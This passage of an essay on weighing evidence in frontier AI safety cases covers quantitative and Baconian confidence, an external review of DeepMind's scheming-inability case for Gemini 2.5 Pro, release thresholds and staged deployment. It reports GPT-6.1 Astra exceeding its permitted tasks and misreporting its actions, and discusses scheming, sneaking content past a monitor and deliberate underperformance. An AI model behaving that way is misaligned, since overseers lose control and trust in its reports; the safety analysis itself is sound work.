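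The reply handles the extreme cases, but it makes the result depend heavily on an earlier yes-or-no decision about whether to accept each subclaim. Suppose assessors accept a subclaim when their confidence in it is at least 80 percent. If they have 95 percent confidence in nineteen subclaims and 80 percent in one, the average is about 94 percent. If their confidence in the weakest subclaim drops to 79 percent, the whole argument is unsupported.

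More broadly, Graydon and Holloway complained that proponents had illustrated their methods with examples but had rarely tested them by experiment or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Many practitioners share their doubts. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, only one had a favourable view of quantitative methods and 13 had an unfavourable one.

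### Counting the doubts removed

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in the 1970s that some reasoning about evidence doesn't use ordinary probability. He called his alternative Baconian, after Francis Bacon, who wanted science to proceed by eliminating rival explanations. On this view, a claim gains support as it survives tests designed to expose different ways it could be false. Safety engineers have a related method called eliminative argumentation.

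If M's developer has listed eight doubts and removed five, the support for the claim is "five out of eight". This isn't a probability of 62.5 percent. At "none out of eight" the developer has no reason yet to believe the claim, whereas a probability of zero would mean the claim is certainly false.

In Cohen's system, a conclusion that needs several claims has as much support as the weakest of them. He was troubled by court cases in which a plaintiff who proves each of two independent points to 70 percent proves the whole case only to 49 percent. Under his rule, seven well-supported components would make a well-supported safety claim, without each having to reach 99.3 percent. But if each component really has a 5 percent chance of failing and they are independent, at least one will fail 30 percent of the time, however good the support for each looked. A court has to settle a dispute about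 the past, and the fair standard of proof is open to argument, but M's customers would be exposed to that 30 percent chance of a failure.

A count of doubts also depends on who drew up the list. A developer can add easy doubts and then remove them, and a critic can add trivial ones that nobody will bother to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of eliminated scenarios is a compromise that keeps the idea of removing doubts but gives each one a probability.

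*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether removing a doubt raises confidence or only restores it. In terms of probability, it raises confidence only if the earlier figure already allowed for the doubt. Suppose the developer would be 83 percent confident in a claim if the judge works and 50 percent if it doesn't, and thinks the judge is 90 percent likely to work. The developer's confidence is then about 80 percent, and a successful check of the judge raises it to 83. A developer who had never thought about the judge would have started at 83 percent, dropped to about 80 on realizing the judge might not work, and returned to 83 after the check.

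### Grading the evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to a real AI model. It examines a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of what it is and how its developer runs it, to cause severe harm this way. The company argues that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, because the model did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

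The reviewers asked separately whether the tests reflect the ability in question, whether Gemini really did badly on them, and whether that result carries over to deployment. They graded each claim on a five-point scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini does worse than humans on them | Moderate confirmation |
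| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks sufficient awareness | Weak confirmation |

Under Cohen's rule, the two moderate grades for stealth would have led to a moderate conclusion. The reviewers lowered it to weak because Gemini's failures had other possible explanations. The tests might cover too little of what stealth involves, or tools and other software in deployment might give Gemini abilities it lacked in the tests.

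The number of tests also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each failure were twice as likely in a model without awareness as in one with it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2,048, while three would multiply them by 8. Only two of the five stealth tests provided much evidence. In one, Gemini had to hide the traces of what it had done, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automatic monitor.

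The reviewers gave no numbers because, they explained, the necessary probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More exact arithmetic also wouldn't settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold in deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful.

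Words have their own drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also recall that managers relied on overly favourable risk figures before the Challenger disaster, while engineers had serious concerns that they hadn't expressed in numbers. "Weak confirmation" could also be misread. It describes how much the tests add to the case, but a reader could easily think it describes how likely Gemini is to lack the ability.

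Google DeepMind's argument treats Gemini as safe if it lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and awareness. Someone who was 80 percent confident that it lacks stealth and 80 percent confident that it lacks awareness could be 96 percent confident that it is safe, if the two were independent. The reviewers' more damaging objection is that a model with only one of the abilities could still do severe harm, for example if a user supplied the missing knowledge in a prompt. They recommend requiring the developer to show that the model lacks both, which would lower confidence to 64 percent on the same figures.

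The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, without any stealth. Their other main example is weaker, because the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error in 2012, less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they count more against the safety case's broad headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm" than against its narrower argument about scheming.

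The review has its own limits. Bloomfield helped create the method the team used to judge the safety case, and some of the team's complaints are that Google DeepMind didn't follow that method's conventions. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. It had little contact with the company and couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. Google DeepMind had already listed many of the team's doubts, including the possibility that Gemini underperformed on purpose.

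The reviewers say METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done the most similar work. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, including a March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), reuses the Gemini argument only as additional support in a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. That case adds branches about controls on the AI system, but nobody has yet gathered the evidence for them. The paper describes the case as too immature for an estimate of overall confidence.

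## How much support is enough to release the model?

A release board that reads "weak confirmation" or a confidence of 64 percent still has to decide whether to release M. The right choice depends on both how well the evidence supports the safety hypothesis and how much damage a mistake would do.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science itself requires value judgements. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists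 had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Evaluators can make the same judgement without noticing when they adopt a conventional confidence level. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels. For M's 520 clean prompts, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence and 0.88 percent at 99 percent. If the board's limit were 0.6 percent, M would pass at 95 percent confidence and fail at 99 percent.

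Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough to inoculate monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A single decision to accept or reject it therefore can't suit both uses. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use the vaccine.

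This suits M because its evaluators can't foresee every use. An 84 percent probability that M's harm rate is acceptable might be enough for an engineer who runs M on an isolated machine, but it shouldn't be enough for a hospital.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 84 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 84 percent, which requires another value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept that hypothesis either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, which needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis.

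Carnap's inductive logic was meant to be such a theory, and like Jeffrey, he wanted no rule of acceptance. He thought inductive logic should supply a degree of confirmation, c(h, e), which people would combine with the values they put on the outcomes. Since logic alone fixes c(h, e), reporting it doesn't seem to require accepting a hypothesis that could be false. Jeffrey pointed out in a footnote that the difficulty may return in the choice of confirmation function, which Carnap called a practical decision. For M, the choice between a small λ and a large one could easily change the board's decision.

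Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the board, rather than the evaluators, therefore makes most of the value judgements. The evaluators still make some when they choose a prior and decide whether a borderline answer counts as harmful.

### A threshold for release

Kaur shows how a board can turn its judgement about costs into a requirement for the test. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe M divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The board should release M if

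P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by the cost of a wrong release shows that the odds on "unsafe" must be at most 1/L. If O stands for the prior odds, the likelihood ratio of the test result, with "unsafe" on top, must therefore be no higher than

τ = 1/(L × O)

Suppose a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and M is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable. Then τ is 1/100, so the result has to cut the odds that M is unsafe by a factor of 100. If the acceptable harm rate is half the unsafe rate, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1 percent and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01 percent.

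The next table keeps L at 100 and changes the prior.

| Prior probability that M is unsafe | Clean prompts needed, unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 21 | 201 |
| 5% | 330 | 3,319 | 33,213 |
| 20% | 639 | 6,433 | 64,373 |
| 50% | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 60% | 995 | 10,014 | 100,206 |
| 90% | 1,351 | 13,595 | 136,038 |

In the first column, M's 520 clean prompts are enough only for someone who started with a probability of 12 percent or less that M was unsafe. The developer at 20 percent and the sceptic at 60 percent would both have to keep testing. The prior matters most near the top of the table. A developer who starts at 5 percent needs 330 prompts, but one who starts at 0.9 percent needs none, because the odds are already below 1 in 100. A board should therefore be especially wary of a developer who starts out almost sure that M is safe.

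The number of prompts needed rises slowly with L. It about doubles, from 915 to 1,829, if a wrong release is 10,000 times as bad as a delay instead of 100 times.

These requirements are harder to meet than they look, because they assume the model gives no harmful answers during the test. A model with exactly the acceptable rate of 0.5 percent would get through 915 prompts without a harmful answer only about 1 percent of the time, so a board that required this would nearly always reject it. Kaur's threshold doesn't require a perfect result, since the board can calculate the likelihood ratio for any number of harmful answers. With 15 in 3,000 prompts, the ratio is 0.0097, just low enough to pass, so this longer test can justify a release even though 520 answers with no harmful ones can't.

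The calculation also leaves out doubts about the test itself. If there is a 1 percent chance that the automatic judge passes everything, 915 clean results only halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

Someone also has to choose L. Much of the harm from a delay falls on the developer, while most of the harm from a wrong release may fall on customers and strangers. With a prior of 20 percent, a developer who sets L at 4 can release M without any test, but a regulator who sets it at 100 would ask for 639 clean prompts. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Evaluators who use Kaur's reporting template follow that advice by publishing L and O with the result.

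A board that can't agree on O could use a worst-case prior instead. Salako and Muhammad point out that their conservative method then amounts to a rule of accepting the software if the lowest probability of m further trials without a failure is above a set minimum. Jeffrey discussed a similar rule by the statistician Abraham Wald, which guards against the worst case. Jeffrey thought it too cautious as a general policy but sensible in some situations, and admitted that nobody had explained which ones.

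For M's next 10,000 prompts, that lowest probability was 34 percent. A board that wanted at least 95 percent would have to refuse to release M for that many prompts, but it could ask how many prompts M could answer before the probability fell below 95 percent.

### Releasing M in stages

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem before developers of AI assistants did. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) observe that traditional safety engineers expect the first unit sold to be safe enough for mass production, but developers of self-driving cars may be unable to show this. They propose allowing deployment when the *expected* level of safety is acceptable, even though the true level might be worse, if feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty.

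Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, express this mathematically. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. A developer of self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars are at least as safe. Even if it began with 90 percent confidence that they were a hundred times safer than that, it would need 69 million. They therefore propose a more modest claim, such as a 90 percent probability that a small fleet will have no accident in the next year. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of driving the fleet can do before the risk of a mishap reaches an agreed limit. Each mile without a mishap extends this horizon, which justifies more driving.

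For example, suppose the developer can defend 90 percent confidence that M causes a serious mishap in at most one agent job in a million, and has no view about the other 10 percent. The board will accept a 5 percent risk of a mishap per stage. The table uses Salako and Muhammad's worst-case formula and starts with the 300 jobs of the shadow phase.

| Jobs so far, all without a mishap | Further jobs within the 5% limit |
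|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 300 | about 900 |
| 1,200 | about 3,250 |
| 4,450 | about 9,300 |
| 13,750 | about 18,600 |

In the second row, the worst case for the remaining 10 percent is a mishap rate of about one in 630 jobs. If M's rate were that high, it would have only a 24 percent chance of completing the next 900 jobs without a mishap. So if it does complete them without one, the board can rule out rates that high with more confidence and allow more jobs.

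The horizon is measured in jobs, so its length in days depends on how many customers M has. Ten customers with ten jobs a day each would finish the first 900 jobs in nine days. If the developer then moved to a hundred such customers, they would finish the next 3,250 in just over three days. Bishop and his co-authors found the same effect for a growing fleet of cars, and they recommend controlling the fleet's growth to keep the risk within the limit. A million customers with one job a day each would finish the jobs in the last row in under half an hour, before anyone could investigate a complaint.

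The method limits the risk of early use but can't remove it, since the only way to learn how M behaves with real customers is to let it work for them. If the risk of a mishap is limited to 5 percent in each of four stages, the chance of getting through all four without one could be as low as 81 percent. In a talk to engineers, Strigini (2025) showed how much a small doubt matters at the start. If someone is 90 percent sure that the risk per mission is one in 10 million, but fears it could otherwise be one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the risk claimed in the safety analysis. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

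Staged release therefore suits harms that we could survive and would notice. It is a poor way to find out whether M can help someone build a biological weapon, because the first incident might be the catastrophe. The early customers also have to resemble the later ones. If attackers ignore M until it is popular, thousands of jobs without incident in the first month are weak evidence of what will happen in the sixth.

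Updates cause a further difficulty because they change the system whose record the developer has been building. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that uses the safe operation of an old version of a self-driving car as evidence that a new version is safe, assuming the change was an improvement.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests. The new model was worse in some respects than its predecessor, the flagship GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to slack off when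 a task gets hard.

So the record was mixed, and OpenAI did not let the gain offset the failures. The two may also be connected, since a model that persists with a hard task has more opportunity to exceed its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Such a bar is a threshold like τ, but an outsider can't check it without the measured rates, the prior and the costs behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

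The decision also fits Jeffrey's point about the vaccine. OpenAI did not release the model to users but hoped to train later models from the same base model. The test results were too poor for release but good enough for further training, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not have helped with either decision.

### Deciding before the model is finished

Training can also do harm, since a model may escape its test environment before anyone considers releasing it. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational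 north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how OpenAI intends to decide. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. In Kaur's terms, a veto means that the reviewer with the highest L × O sets the threshold. If three reviewers put L × O at 5, 25 and 150, they would need 320, 639 and 995 clean prompts respectively at an unsafe rate of 1 percent, so the training team would have to provide 995. The veto protects against one overconfident reviewer but not against commercial pressure that all the reviewers share as employees.

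By November the company had extended the idea to the whole life of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next: research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. Because the first two stages happen inside the company, this form of staged release exposes fewer outsiders to the early risk. But staff who use a model for their own work are unlike the public, and even less like attackers.

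OpenAI has since called for developers to share such thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should lie or what a developer must show to pass it. Its main argument is that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. That lost ground is part of the harm done by a needless delay. If its rivals had to wait too, delay would harm each company less, so L would rise and every board would have reason to demand stronger evidence. Halving the harm from delay doubles L, which at an unsafe rate of 1 percent adds only about 138 clean prompts to the number needed.
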